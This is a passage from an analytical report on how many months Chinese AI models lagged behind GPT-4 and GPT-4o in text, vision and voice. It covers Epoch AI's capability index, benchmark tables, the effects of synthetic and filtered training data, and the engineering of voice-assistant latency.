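Chinese developers took about 14 months to match GPT-4 in text and four to eight months to match GPT-4o. They took longer than that to match GPT-4o's voice on most tests. They were usually faster in vision than in text, except on college-level questions about pictures.

### How Epoch AI arrives at seven months

The best-known estimate of the text lag comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It found that from 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed the best US models by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. A US model held the top score throughout that period.

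Epoch AI measures models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which can compare two models even if they took different tests. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the score to expect:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes from there. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 150 should score

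1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) ≈ 0.72

or 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, is equally difficult but has a slope of only 0.08, so the same model should score 59%. In practice Epoch AI starts from the scores and looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best explain all of them together. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

For each day in the period, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and measures how long it has been since the best US model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. It then averages these lags. The longest lag, 14 months, comes from GPT-4, which no Chinese model matched until May 2024.

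The ECI mostly measures ability with text. It started with nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and *Included benchmarks* now lists 59. Most of them test knowledge, mathematics, coding or work as an agent. A few, such as VPCT and GeoBench, use images, but MMMU isn't among them, and none tests speech. The index is a reasonable proxy for ability with text, but a poor guide to vision or voice. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model can have a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field.

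### Why the open-weight gap is a different quantity

The gap between open-weight and closed models differs from the gap between China and the United States, though people often quote the first as if it were the second. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average between January and late May 2026. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

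The 2026 estimate uses a lenient matching rule. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark scores many times and refitted the index each time. An open-weight model counted as caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of these refits. If the open-weight model's main estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the gap would grow from four months to six.

The measured gap also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. For hacking skills, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of 4 to 7 months.

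The lag for Chinese models and the lag for open-weight models are similar in size because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. But each comparison includes models that the other leaves out. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, has an ECI of 127.8, compared with 128.5 for GPT-4o. By the one-point rule, it matched GPT-4o after 71 days, about two months before any Chinese model with an ECI score. Qwen-VL-Max and Doubao are Chinese but closed, so an open-weight comparison would leave out some of the earliest Chinese matches in vision and voice.

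*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives a more recent estimate for Chinese models specifically. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier on a preliminary ECI score, but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis' index, which gives more than half its weight to coding and agent tasks. The choice of index therefore changed the estimated gap for the same model by about three months or more.

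### When Chinese models matched GPT-4 and GPT-4o in text

The vision and voice lags each measure the time from one US model to the first Chinese model that matched it, so they aren't comparable with a text lag averaged over every day since 2023. Text lags can also be measured from one model to its first match, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o each have a single start date.

| US model (ECI) | Chinese model (ECI) | Date of Chinese model | Lag in days |
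| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (125.8) | DeepSeek-V2 (125.5), a tie | 7 May 2024 | 420 |
| GPT-4 (125.8) | Qwen2.5-72B (129.3) | 19 September 2024 | 555 |
| GPT-4o (128.5) | Qwen2.5-72B (129.3), a tie | 19 September 2024 | 129 |
| GPT-4o (128.4) | DeepSeek-V3 (132.3) | 26 December 2024 | 227 |

The scores in the first three rows come from the data behind Epoch AI's seven-month estimate. The last row uses Epoch AI's October 2025 data, which include a separate score for the original DeepSeek-V3. The later data combine it with a stronger version from March 2025 and give both a score of 136.5.

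The 420-day estimate of the GPT-4 lag could be too high, because Epoch AI doesn't score models with too few benchmark results. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B, for example, came out on 4 February 2024 and has no score. If it was as good as GPT-4, the lag was 327 days. The 555-day estimate for clearly beating GPT-4 is also an upper limit, since several unscored Chinese models came out in the months before Qwen2.5-72B.

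A Chinese text model first matched GPT-4o in either September, with Qwen2.5-72B, or December, with DeepSeek-V3. The date is uncertain because Epoch AI gives a single score to Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-VL, the vision-language model that Alibaba released four months later. The text model alone might have scored lower. If it scored more than 1.8 points lower, it did not match GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-V3 was the first scored Chinese model to do so.

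DeepSeek-V3 is the safer choice for dating the text match. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* also uses it, although DeepSeek-V3 scores slightly below GPT-4o in its average of four benchmarks (94.1 to 95.5). A range of 129 to 227 days is therefore fairer than either figure alone.

The text lags for GPT-4 and GPT-4o are near opposite ends of Epoch AI's range of four to 14 months, so the seven-month average is a misleading standard for GPT-4V or GPT-4o. For instance, Chinese models took nine months from GPT-4V's rollout to match it on MMMU, which is longer than the average but much shorter than the 14 months they took to match the same model in text.

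### The lags side by side

The table gives lags in months. Where the announcement and the public release fell on the same day, both columns show the same figure.

| US model and ability | First Chinese match | From announcement | From public release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Text** | | | |
| GPT-4: ECI | DeepSeek-V2 (a tie) | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o: ECI | Qwen2.5-72B (a tie) | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o: ECI, by a wider margin | DeepSeek-V3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
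| **Vision** | | | |
| GPT-4V: documents | Qwen-VL-Plus | 8.5–10.2 | 2.1–3.8 |
| GPT-4V: charts | Qwen-VL-Max | 10.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4V: college-level questions (MMMU) | InternVL2-Pro | 15.7 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o: documents | Qwen-VL-Max (a tie) | −3.8 | −3.8 |
| GPT-4o: charts | InternVL2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o: video | Qwen2-VL (a tie) | about 4 | about 4 |
| GPT-4o: college-level questions (MMMU) | InternVL 2.5 (a tie) | 6.8 | 6.8 |
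| **Voice** | | | |
| GPT-4o: any speech-to-speech model | GLM-4-Voice | at most 7–8 | at most 2–3 |
| GPT-4o: listeners' preference, in Chinese | Doubao | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o: spoken conversation, in Chinese | Step-Audio 2 | about 14 | 9–10 |
| GPT-4o: answers to spoken questions (VoiceBench) | Qwen3-Omni, thinking version | about 16 | about 12 |
| GPT-4o: spoken reasoning (Big Bench Audio) | Step-Audio R1.1 | at most about 24 | at most about 20 |

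The MMMU lag for GPT-4o uses the release date that Epoch AI lists for InternVL 2.5, 6 December 2024.

The text dates are better supported than most of the vision and voice dates. For text, Epoch AI combines developers' scores with its own tests and independent leaderboards, while most of the vision and voice matches depend on the developers' figures.

The ECI is also a demanding standard, because a model has to do well across many hard tests. A Chinese model probably matched GPT-4 on some single text skill, such as answering questions in Chinese, well before May 2024. The closest equivalent to the ECI for vision is MMMU, which covers many subjects instead of a single skill such as reading charts.

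### Vision against text

OpenAI first publicly showed GPT-4's text and image abilities on the same day. Chinese models matched GPT-4 on documents and charts by January 2024, on text in May and on MMMU in July. Counting from that first showing, MMMU took 58 days longer than text. Counting from each ability's public release, MMMU took 137 days less than text.

Changing the start date therefore doesn't alter the finding that Chinese models matched GPT-4V at reading documents and charts sooner than they matched GPT-4 in text. It does alter the finding for MMMU, which also depends on the matching rule, since InternVL2-Pro beat GPT-4V on MMMU 77 days before Qwen2.5-72B clearly beat GPT-4 in text.

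The start date can't affect the comparison for GPT-4o, so only the matching rule matters. Chinese models again matched its reading of documents and charts sooner than its text. InternVL 2.5 tied GPT-4o on MMMU 78 days after Qwen2.5-72B tied it in text, but 20 days before DeepSeek-V3 clearly beat it in text. The second comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets a tie against a clear win. None of the Chinese vision-language models considered here had clearly beaten GPT-4o on MMMU by late January 2025, a month after DeepSeek-V3 came out. If the same standard applies to both, the vision lag on college-level questions was at least a month longer than the text lag.

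A separate comparison of the best models from each country points the same way. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual survey from Stanford University, gives the US lead over China on MMMU and on MMLU, a text benchmark of academic questions:

| Benchmark | US lead at the end of 2023 (points) | US lead at the end of 2024 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (text) | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU (text and images) | 13.5 | 8.1 |

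Chinese models started closer to US models in vision than in text, but ended further behind. The table can't be used to work out how many months separated the two abilities, because points on MMMU and MMLU aren't equivalent and strong models may have been bunching near the top of MMLU by late 2024. The US models in the comparison also changed over time. InternVL 2.5 matched GPT-4o on MMMU in December 2024, so most of the remaining 8.1-point gap must be the lead that newer US models had over GPT-4o.

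### Voice against text

Chinese developers took longer to match GPT-4o's voice than its text on every quality test in the table, counting from the model's announcement. Counting from the voice's public release reverses only one of these results. Doubao's win with Chinese listeners came 3.9 months after that release, a slightly shorter lag than the shortest one for text.

The other voice lags remain longer than the text lags. Step-Audio 2's lag would be 7.5 months or less, the longer of the two text lags for GPT-4o, only if it were measured from mid-November 2024 or later. By then OpenAI had already released GPT-4o's voice to subscribers and developers.

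The ECI measures whether a model gives correct answers, so VoiceBench and Big Bench Audio are fairer comparisons with it than a vote on which voice people like. Both suggest a longer lag than in text, although the Big Bench Audio figure is an upper limit. But people use voice assistants for conversation, and by that measure ByteDance may have caught up about as quickly as Chinese developers did in text.

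### Comparing breakthroughs with breakthroughs

GPT-4o's text is a flawed standard for its voice because GPT-4o was a big step forward in speech but a small one in text. Chinese developers therefore had much less to catch up on in text. GPT-4o scored only about one ECI point more than the version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI had released a month earlier, while GPT-4 scored about nine points more than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

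A better comparison may be between the first models to make a large advance in each ability:

| Advance | Lag from announcement (months) | Lag from public release (months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, text | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4V, images | 8.5–15.7 | 2.1–9.3 |
| GPT-4o, voice (without Big Bench Audio) | 8.3 to about 16 | 3.9 to about 12 |

In this comparison, the vision and voice lags were about as long as the text lag when counted from the announcement and shorter when counted from the public release, with the possible exception of Big Bench Audio. If Qwen1.5-72B had matched GPT-4 in February 2024, the text lag would drop to 10.7 months, but every vision lag counted from the public release would still be shorter.

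Multimodal lags were therefore not always longer than text lags. They were longer on most tests of GPT-4o's voice, and probably on MMMU's college-level questions about pictures, but Chinese models matched GPT-4o's document reading months before its text. When a model's vision and voice are compared with its own text abilities, the vision lag was generally shorter than the text lag and the voice lag longer, with MMMU as the main exception. Comparisons between breakthroughs show little sign that either vision or voice took longer than text.

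### Whether the order had reversed by 2026

By 2026, Chinese models were matching US models sooner on MMMU than on the ECI. The ECI lags below are based on the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, with the one-point rule for ties.

| US model | Days until a Chinese match on the ECI | Days until a Chinese match on MMMU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | at most 236 | at most 191 |
| GPT-5.1 | at most 138 | at most 93 |

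The MMMU lag is 45 days shorter than the ECI lag in both rows, but the two rows amount to one result because the same Chinese models provide the match in each, Qwen3.6 Plus on the ECI and Seed 2.0 Pro on MMMU. MMMU was also close to saturation by then.

A newer visual test suggests the opposite. Epoch AI questioned models on 60 photographs of people's progress in assembling three pieces of IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. That is three months more than their average gap on the ECI earlier in the year. The test is small and doesn't compare countries, but it fits the 2026 results from Hong Kong, in which Chinese models were still behind in reasoning about pictures, so a general reversal in vision is unlikely.

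By 2026, Chinese developers were ahead in voice on some measures and well behind on others. StepFun led Big Bench Audio in spring 2026, and ByteDance released full-duplex voice 90 days before OpenAI, while Chinese models were still months behind on the ECI. But Alibaba's voice models ranked near the bottom when people voted after live calls.

### How much a few cases can support

All of these comparisons use very few US models, and the comparison of voice with text for the same model uses only GPT-4o. Text lags ranged from about four to 14 months, so a 14-month voice lag could reflect something particular to GPT-4o rather than a general difficulty with speech.

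The vision lag also depends on the text lag, because InternVL 2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL are built on Qwen2.5-72B, the language model that first tied with GPT-4o in text. The developers needed that model first, so the vision matches could hardly have come before the text match. The version of InternVL2 that beat GPT-4o on charts uses Meta's Llama 3, so that result relied partly on an American model.

Selection could bias the lags in either direction. GPT-4V and GPT-4o are famous because they were unusually far ahead when OpenAI showed them, so the lags behind them are probably longer than those behind a typical US release. Chinese developers tend to publish the tests on which their models do well, which makes the lags look shorter. Less well-known Chinese models may have matched OpenAI's earlier without anyone testing them, which would make the lags look longer. There is no good way to tell how far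 these effects cancel out, so differences of a month or two between the text, vision and voice lags are not very meaningful.

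## Testing whether data explains the lags

Chinese developers may have lagged because they lacked the right training data. Vision-language and voice models learn largely from paired examples, such as a picture with its description or a spoken question with a spoken answer. If a shortage of pairs caused the delays, Chinese models should have caught up quickly where pairs are plentiful, as with documents, charts and Chinese text, and slowly where they are scarce, as with spontaneous conversation between two people.

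### Where the lags fit

| Ability | Where developers can get pairs | Lag from public release (months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4V: reading documents | PDF files, which usually contain their own text | 2.1–3.8 |
| GPT-4V: reading charts | programs that draw charts from tables of numbers | 3.8 |
| GPT-4V: college-level questions (MMMU) | people with expert knowledge | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o: understanding sounds | labelled recordings | about 6 |
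| GPT-4o: answering spoken questions (VoiceBench) | written questions read aloud by a speech synthesiser | about 12 |
| GPT-4o: conversation in Chinese | recordings of real conversations | 3.9 to about 10 |

The vision lags fit the prediction. Document pairs are easy to produce because a program can turn a PDF page into an image and match it with the text in the file, without anyone transcribing the page. There is no similar automatic way to produce good questions about circuit diagrams.

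The voice lags were mostly longer than those for documents and charts, which also fits the data explanation, but their order does not. Developers can turn millions of written questions into spoken ones with a speech synthesiser, so if data explained the lags, Chinese models should have matched GPT-4o at answering spoken questions before they matched it in conversation. The developers' own tests suggest the opposite, although they differ too much to establish the order. Even so, a shortage of recorded conversations can't easily explain a 12-month lag in answering questions.

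### How much data the models had

The developers' papers report amounts in different units, and few of them give the share of data that other models made.

| Model | Reported training data | Part made or labelled by other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-VL | 1.4 billion image-text pairs | about 21% of the pairs have synthetic captions |
| InternVL 1.5 | 5.1 million fine-tuning examples, after pre-training | text labels for up to 32% of the pre-training data |
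| Qwen2-VL | 1.4 trillion tokens | some, share not given |
| InternVL 2.5 78B | about 120 billion tokens, including 16.3 million fine-tuning examples | several sets from GPT-4V and GPT-4o |
| Step-Audio | about 10.7 million hours of audio | about 7% of the hours |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 300 billion tokens of audio data, 800 billion of images and video, 100 billion of video with sound | not given |
| Step-Audio 2 | 8 million hours of audio | at least 57 billion tokens |
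| Qwen3.5-Omni | over 100 million hours of audio and video | transcripts for 40 million hours |

Bai and colleagues at Alibaba started with 5 billion image-text pairs for Qwen-VL and discarded 72% of them. They kept only 14% of the English part of LAION, a public collection of web images with captions, but 97% of the Chinese part. About 23% of the remaining pairs were in Chinese, and two-thirds of those came from Alibaba's own collection. Alibaba therefore had a source of images with Chinese text that developers relying on public data lacked.

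InternVL's developers used public data and filled gaps in it with software. For InternVL 1.5, Chen and colleagues labeled Chinese and English web images with text-recognition software and used language models to translate English examples into Chinese. Translation takes little work, but it doesn't change the pictures. A photograph of an American diner with a Chinese caption teaches a model the Chinese words for pancakes but doesn't teach it about Chinese food. The team credits its bilingual data for InternVL 1.5's strong scores in Chinese.

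The amount of training data is a poor guide to which model was better. InternVL 2.5 beat Qwen2-VL on MMMU, 70.1% to 64.5%, after training on 120 billion tokens, less than a tenth as many as Qwen2-VL. Chen and colleagues attribute this to InternVL's large encoder. The comparison is a little unfair to Qwen2-VL, because InternVL's total leaves out the encoder's earlier training, which included 146 billion tokens alongside a smaller language model. InternVL 2.5 also had a newer language model. Qwen2-VL still did better on documents, 96.5% to 95.1%. InternVL3, the next version, used 200 billion tokens and 21.7 million fine-tuning examples, according to *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025).

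In speech, the kind of data probably matters more than the number of hours. *Step-Audio* lists 7.3 million hours of audio for which the model only had to predict how a recording continues, which requires no transcript or reply. The paper lists no separate category of conversations in the model's pre-training data. Step-Audio 2 used about a quarter fewer hours, but about 30% of its pre-training audio tokens came from speech-to-speech conversations, going by the breakdown in the *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report*. Step-Audio 2 was the StepFun model that beat GPT-4o in Chinese. StepFun also changed the design, so the data may not explain all of the improvement.

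Alibaba's figures show how fast the supply grew. In Qwen2.5-Omni, each audio token covers 40 milliseconds, according to Xu and colleagues, so its 300 billion tokens of audio data represent at most

300 billion × 0.04 seconds ≈ 3.3 million hours

A year later, Qwen3.5-Omni used over 100 million hours of audio and video. Its main pre-training stage included nearly 2 trillion audio tokens and 0.92 trillion text tokens, according to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*.

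### Captions written by GPT-4V

Ordinary captions are short. In COCO, a widely used set of photographs, captions written by people average 52 characters, enough to say that some children are waiting for a train. They leave out the colour of the train, the platform number and the warning on the sign, so a model trained on them has few examples that connect words to visual details.

In November 2023, about two months after GPT-4V reached ChatGPT users, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ShareGPT4V*, described a way round this. The team, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the University of Science and Technology of China, worked as follows:

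1. It collected about 100,000 images, half of them from COCO and the rest from other photograph collections and the web.
2. It asked GPT-4V to describe each one in detail. The prompt varied with the source. For a famous landmark, for example, it included the name so that GPT-4V could add relevant facts. The captions averaged 942 characters.
3. It trained its own captioning model on those 100,000 captions.
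4. That model wrote captions for 1.2 million images, which took the equivalent of 44 days on one Nvidia A100 chip.
5. The team used both sets of captions to train a vision-language model.

Ten volunteers compared captions from GPT-4V and the team's captioning model. They preferred GPT-4V's in 38.2% of cases and the team's in 35.3%, and found the rest about equally good. So 100,000 examples were enough to copy most of GPT-4V's ability to describe ordinary pictures.

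Other Chinese developers soon used the captions. InternVL 1.5 trained on ShareGPT4V in both English and Chinese, along with several other sets of GPT-4V's answers, and InternVL 2.5 added sets made with GPT-4o. OpenAI's releases gave its rivals some of the data they needed to catch up, which probably shortened the vision lags. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, of training on American models' outputs on an industrial scale.

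From captions, a model can learn the name of a landmark, where things are in a picture and what a sign says. It can also learn GPT-4V's mistakes, such as a dish that isn't on the pictured menu. It can't learn a skill that never appears in captions. For example, even a thorough description of a circuit diagram doesn't show how to calculate the current. This may be one reason captions helped more with everyday pictures than with MMMU.

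A student model trained only on GPT-4V's answers may also struggle to surpass it. In *Towards Open-ended Visual Quality Comparison* (2024), researchers trained a model to compare image quality, for instance by judging which of two photographs is blurrier. The model didn't beat GPT-4V when they used only GPT-4V's labels, but it beat GPT-4V on question-answering tests when they added data from other sources.

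### Spoken conversations made from text

StepFun used a similar trick for voice, but started from written conversations instead of pictures. Suppose it has a text exchange in which a user asks for a train to Shanghai on Friday and an assistant lists three:

1. Language models rewrite the exchange as a script in everyday spoken language. The user might now say "Hi, I need to get to Shanghai, Friday if possible."
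2. A program inserts instructions about emotion and speed at random points, so the user might sound worried and talk fast.
3. A speech synthesiser reads the lines aloud, drawing on a library of about 50,000 voices.
4. The voice model trains on the resulting audio and learns to produce the assistant's side.

StepFun also had language models write scripts with emotions that suit the situation. A reasoning model then generated step-by-step reasoning about how to respond to a worried user, and StepFun trained Step-Audio 2 on those examples.

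This method transfers a text model's knowledge and much of its politeness to speech, and it provides a huge variety of voices. But how realistic the emotions sound depends on the synthesiser. If it reads every worried line in the same trembling voice, the model may not recognise worry in someone who goes quiet.

Speech synthesised from scripts is much worse at teaching timing, because people in a script speak one after another. If the user murmurs "mm-hm" while the assistant is listing trains, the murmur has to go on its own line, and the synthesiser will normally play it after the list instead of over it. A developer could overlap the two recordings, but would then have to decide where each murmur belongs. Good rules for that would have to come from recordings of real people, which the developer was trying to do without. Hesitations are easier to write into a script, but the developer still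 has to guess how long they last.

StepFun was still looking for natural conversation in 2026. *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) describes using one model to label the setting, noise and speakers in recordings, and another to transcribe details such as hesitations. StepFun ended up with 1,500 hours of natural conversational speech for fine-tuning. The effort suggests that good examples were hard to find, although the number of hours isn't proof of scarcity, because fine-tuning sets are usually small. Synthetic speech had also become common enough that the data pipeline in *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* checked each clip for artificial voices, as well as counting its speakers.

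### What happens when only the data change

The best way to test the data explanation is to train the same model on different data. In *ShareGPT4V*, Chen and colleagues trained the same model on 558,000 images with two sets of captions, one from an older program and one of their own. *VILA²* (2024) compares a model trained for an extra round on its old data with one trained for that round on captions the model had rewritten.

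The InternVL papers contain no test that isolates the effect of data this well, but two comparisons come close. InternVL2 8B and InternVL 2.5 8B have the same language model and encoders of the same size. For the later version, the developers more than doubled the fine-tuning data, filtered it and trained the encoder further. They also made a few changes to the training method, so the gains are probably a little larger than the data alone would have produced. InternVL 2.5 26B and 78B allow the reverse comparison, because they have the same encoder and fine-tuning data but language models of 20 and 72 billion parameters.

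| Change | Benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better captions for the same images | MMBench (general picture questions) | 66.2 | 68.3 | 2.1 |
| | SEED (general picture questions) | 66.9 | 68.9 | 2.0 |
| Rewritten captions instead of an extra round on old ones | MMMU | 33.9 | 35.8 | 1.9 |
| | TextVQA (text in photographs) | 61.9 | 62.5 | 0.6 |
| More and cleaner data, InternVL2 to 2.5 at 8B | DocVQA (documents) | 91.6 | 93.0 | 1.4 |
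| | MMMU | 52.6 | 56.0 | 3.4 |
| | MathVista (mathematics) | 58.3 | 64.4 | 6.1 |
| | VCR (restoring hidden text in pictures) | 37.9 | 92.6 | 54.7 |
| Larger language model, InternVL 2.5 26B to 78B | DocVQA (documents) | 94.0 | 95.1 | 1.1 |
| | MMMU | 60.0 | 70.1 | 10.1 |

Better data usually raised scores by a few points. Some of the gains are small enough to be partly luck. A score of 34% on MMMU has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 1.9-point gain isn't strong evidence by itself. But the improvements all go in the same direction, and an extra round of training on the old captions did almost nothing. *VILA²* also shows that developers didn't always need GPT-4V to write better captions.

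VCR is the exception. InternVL 2.5's training data includes a set made for this task, and its score rose from far below GPT-4o's 91.6% to slightly above it. On VCR alone, one new dataset would have seemed to eliminate the lag. Data can therefore close a gap quickly when developers can produce examples that look like the test, as they can with documents and charts. This also makes such tests weaker evidence that a model has caught up in general.

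On MMMU, the language model mattered more. Replacing it raised the score by 10.1 points, three times the gain from more and cleaner data at 8B. This supports the earlier evidence that Chinese models were slow to match GPT-4V on MMMU because of their language models rather than a shortage of pictures. (Language models learn from data too, so a shortage of good text could still have caused part of the delay.)

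How developers use data also matters. Using ShareGPT4V in both stages of training raised a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5's MMBench score from 64.3% to 68.8%. When Chen and colleagues kept the vision encoder frozen during pre-training, the model reached only 66.6%, so about half the gain depended on letting the encoder learn from the new captions. GPT-4V scored 77.0%, so even training with the encoder unfrozen closed only about a third of the gap, although the two models' scores come from different papers.

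Replacing just 3.5% of the examples in a fine-tuning set with GPT-4V captions raised Qwen-VL-Chat's MMBench score by 1.5 points. Alibaba hadn't released the version of the model from before its chat training, so the experiment had to start from the finished chatbot, which may have changed the size of the gain.

### Filtering as a separate cause

A few bad examples can harm a model even when its developer has plenty of data. Chen and colleagues found that a few thousand repetitive samples, out of the millions used to fine-tune InternVL, could make a model repeat itself endlessly. The problem was worst in long answers, which give a model many chances to get stuck. InternVL2 often got stuck when reasoning step by step about olympiad problems.

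InternVL 2.5's developers had a language model score text examples from 0 to 10 and dropped those below a threshold such as 7. They also searched all the data except high-quality academic sets of picture questions for repetition, and had people check what the search found. They credit this filtering for part of the model's improvement in step-by-step reasoning, which it used to score 70.1% on MMMU. They didn't train the same model without the filter, so the size of its effect is unknown.

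*MAmmoTH-VL* (2024) ran a cleaner test, training the same small model once on a million filtered examples and once on a million unfiltered ones. Filtering helped, especially with charts, diagrams and documents, which made up most of the examples it removed. So machine-made data for these tasks was plentiful, but some of it was wrong.

Alibaba used its own reward models to filter Qwen2.5-VL's fine-tuning data, and models derived from Qwen2.5-VL then helped clean the data for Qwen3-VL, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*. A developer with one good model can therefore make better data for the next, which may partly explain why the vision lags shrank. It is hard to call this purely a data advantage, since the filtering models are themselves products of earlier engineering. The effect of data is also hard to isolate in *InternVL3* (2025), which attributes a gain of over 11 points on Mantis-Eval,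 a test with several images per question, to a new pre-training method and better data together.

### Whether Chinese developers were really short of data

A general shortage of data is unlikely. Alibaba had 220 million Chinese image-text pairs of its own in 2023, and StepFun had millions of hours of audio by February 2025. When Qwen3.5-Omni answered spoken questions less well than written ones, Alibaba trained it on the model's own answers to written questions rather than on more recordings. Any shortage was limited to particular kinds of data, above all two-way conversation.

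ByteDance runs Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, which gives it access to an enormous amount of audio and video. It was also the first Chinese developer to report beating GPT-4o in spoken conversation, about six months before StepFun. This fits the data explanation, but ByteDance also had more money and more users than StepFun, and either could have produced the same result. Many short videos have one person talking over music, which is good material for learning accents and expressive speech but not when to let someone else speak. ByteDance described the conversations it used for Doubao's voice as selected and synthetic, so it apparently couldn't rely on natural recordings alone either.

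The largest gap in the evidence is that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much recorded conversation it used to train GPT-4o. If it had a large collection of two-way speech that Chinese developers lacked, data could explain much of the voice lag. If OpenAI, like the Chinese developers, had to synthesise most of its conversations, the shared shortage would help explain why GPT-4o's voice was hard to build, but not why Chinese developers took longer to match its voice than its text, unless they also started later.

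## Testing whether engineering explains the lags

Chinese developers may also have lagged because live conversation is hard to engineer. A voice assistant has to start replying within about a second and stop when the user interrupts, even when many people are using it at once. If this difficulty caused the delays, models should do well on recorded questions before they do well in live calls, and even OpenAI should have needed a long time to turn its demonstration into a product.

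Alibaba's models fit the first prediction. In 2026 they ranked near the top of a test of spoken reasoning and near the bottom when people voted after live calls. Comparing dates across companies gives the opposite result. ByteDance reported that listeners preferred Doubao to GPT-4o in January 2025, eight months before an Alibaba model matched GPT-4o on VoiceBench, which scores only the text of the answers. This is weak evidence against the engineering explanation, because Doubao might also have matched GPT-4o on VoiceBench early.

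### The 134 days between GPT-4o's demonstration and its voice release

OpenAI released GPT-4o's text and image input on the day it announced the model, but most subscribers waited 134 days for voice. The same network handles text, images and voice, so the wait gives a rough idea of how much work a voice product needs once the model can produce speech.

At the announcement, OpenAI said it still had to work on infrastructure, usability and safety. In a statement of 25 June, which 9to5Google (2024) reproduced, it said it was improving the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content, improving the user experience and preparing to serve millions of people in real time. TechRadar's *ChatGPT fans are furious as OpenAI delays rollout of next-gen Voice Mode* (2024) adds that the timetable depended on meeting a "high safety and reliability bar".

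Some of the work was clearly about safety. Outside testers looked for risks in four rounds, and they used the iPhone app and held real-time conversations only in the last one. OpenAI also trained the model not to identify people by their voices, which raised the share of correct refusals from 83% to 98%. A separate classifier checks GPT-4o's voice while it is speaking and blocks the reply if the voice no longer matches the chosen preset. This safety measure is also an engineering problem, because the check has to keep up with the speech.

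OpenAI took even longer, 195 days, to release GPT-4V after demonstrating it, although questions about photographs don't need answers within a third of a second. Long waits can therefore have causes other than the engineering needed for live conversation, so the 134 days are best read as an upper limit on how much that engineering delayed GPT-4o's voice after the announcement.

ByteDance released Doubao's voice 252 days after that announcement. If it also needed 134 days to turn a working model into a product, it had the model after 118 days, slightly sooner than Chinese developers matched GPT-4o on text. ByteDance hasn't said how long it took, so this calculation only illustrates how product work could make a developer seem slow.

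### Where the time goes in one reply

Suppose a user asks a voice assistant for a train to Shanghai on Friday. The assistant runs Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni and waits for half a second of silence before replying. Alibaba published the model's processing times for one user, excluding network delay. The other figures are illustrative.

| Step | Milliseconds | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capturing the last bit of sound | 20 | illustrative |
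| Network, from phone to server | 40 | illustrative |
| Waiting for silence (endpoint detection) | 500 | illustrative |
| Processing the last speech and producing the first text token | 160 | published |
| Producing the first speech token and turning it into sound | 74 | published |
| Network, from server to phone | 40 | illustrative |
| Storing a little sound so that playback doesn't stutter | 60 | illustrative |
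| Total | 894 | |

The model accounts for only about a quarter of the total. Making it twice as fast would save 117 milliseconds. Halving the silence would save 250, but the assistant would then interrupt more people who had merely paused. (A real system can overlap some steps, for example by processing the last sounds during the silence.)

With six callers on one machine, the whole reply would take about 1.8 seconds. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* shows the wait for the first text token growing from 88 to 673 milliseconds under heavy use, although it describes the time to the first token as "largely unaffected".

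Reasoning can take longer than everything in the table. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 took 1.12 seconds to produce its first sound with minimal reasoning and 2.33 seconds with high reasoning, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. More reasoning can therefore raise a model's score on recorded questions but make it worse to talk to.

Agora, which sells real-time voice technology and so has a commercial interest in the subject, timed ChatGPT from the end of the user's speech to the first sound of the reply. GPT-Live, which has no separate endpoint detector, was 205 milliseconds faster than Advanced Voice Mode at the median, and its timing varied a fifth as much. It mistook 1 of 60 false interruptions for a real one, compared with 22 for Advanced Voice Mode. These results suggest that the new design improved consistency more than speed.

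### How Chinese developers cut the delay

An ordinary audio encoder compares every moment of a recording with every other, so it can't finish until the user stops talking. Xu and colleagues avoided this in Qwen2.5-Omni by making the encoder process the audio in separate two-second blocks.

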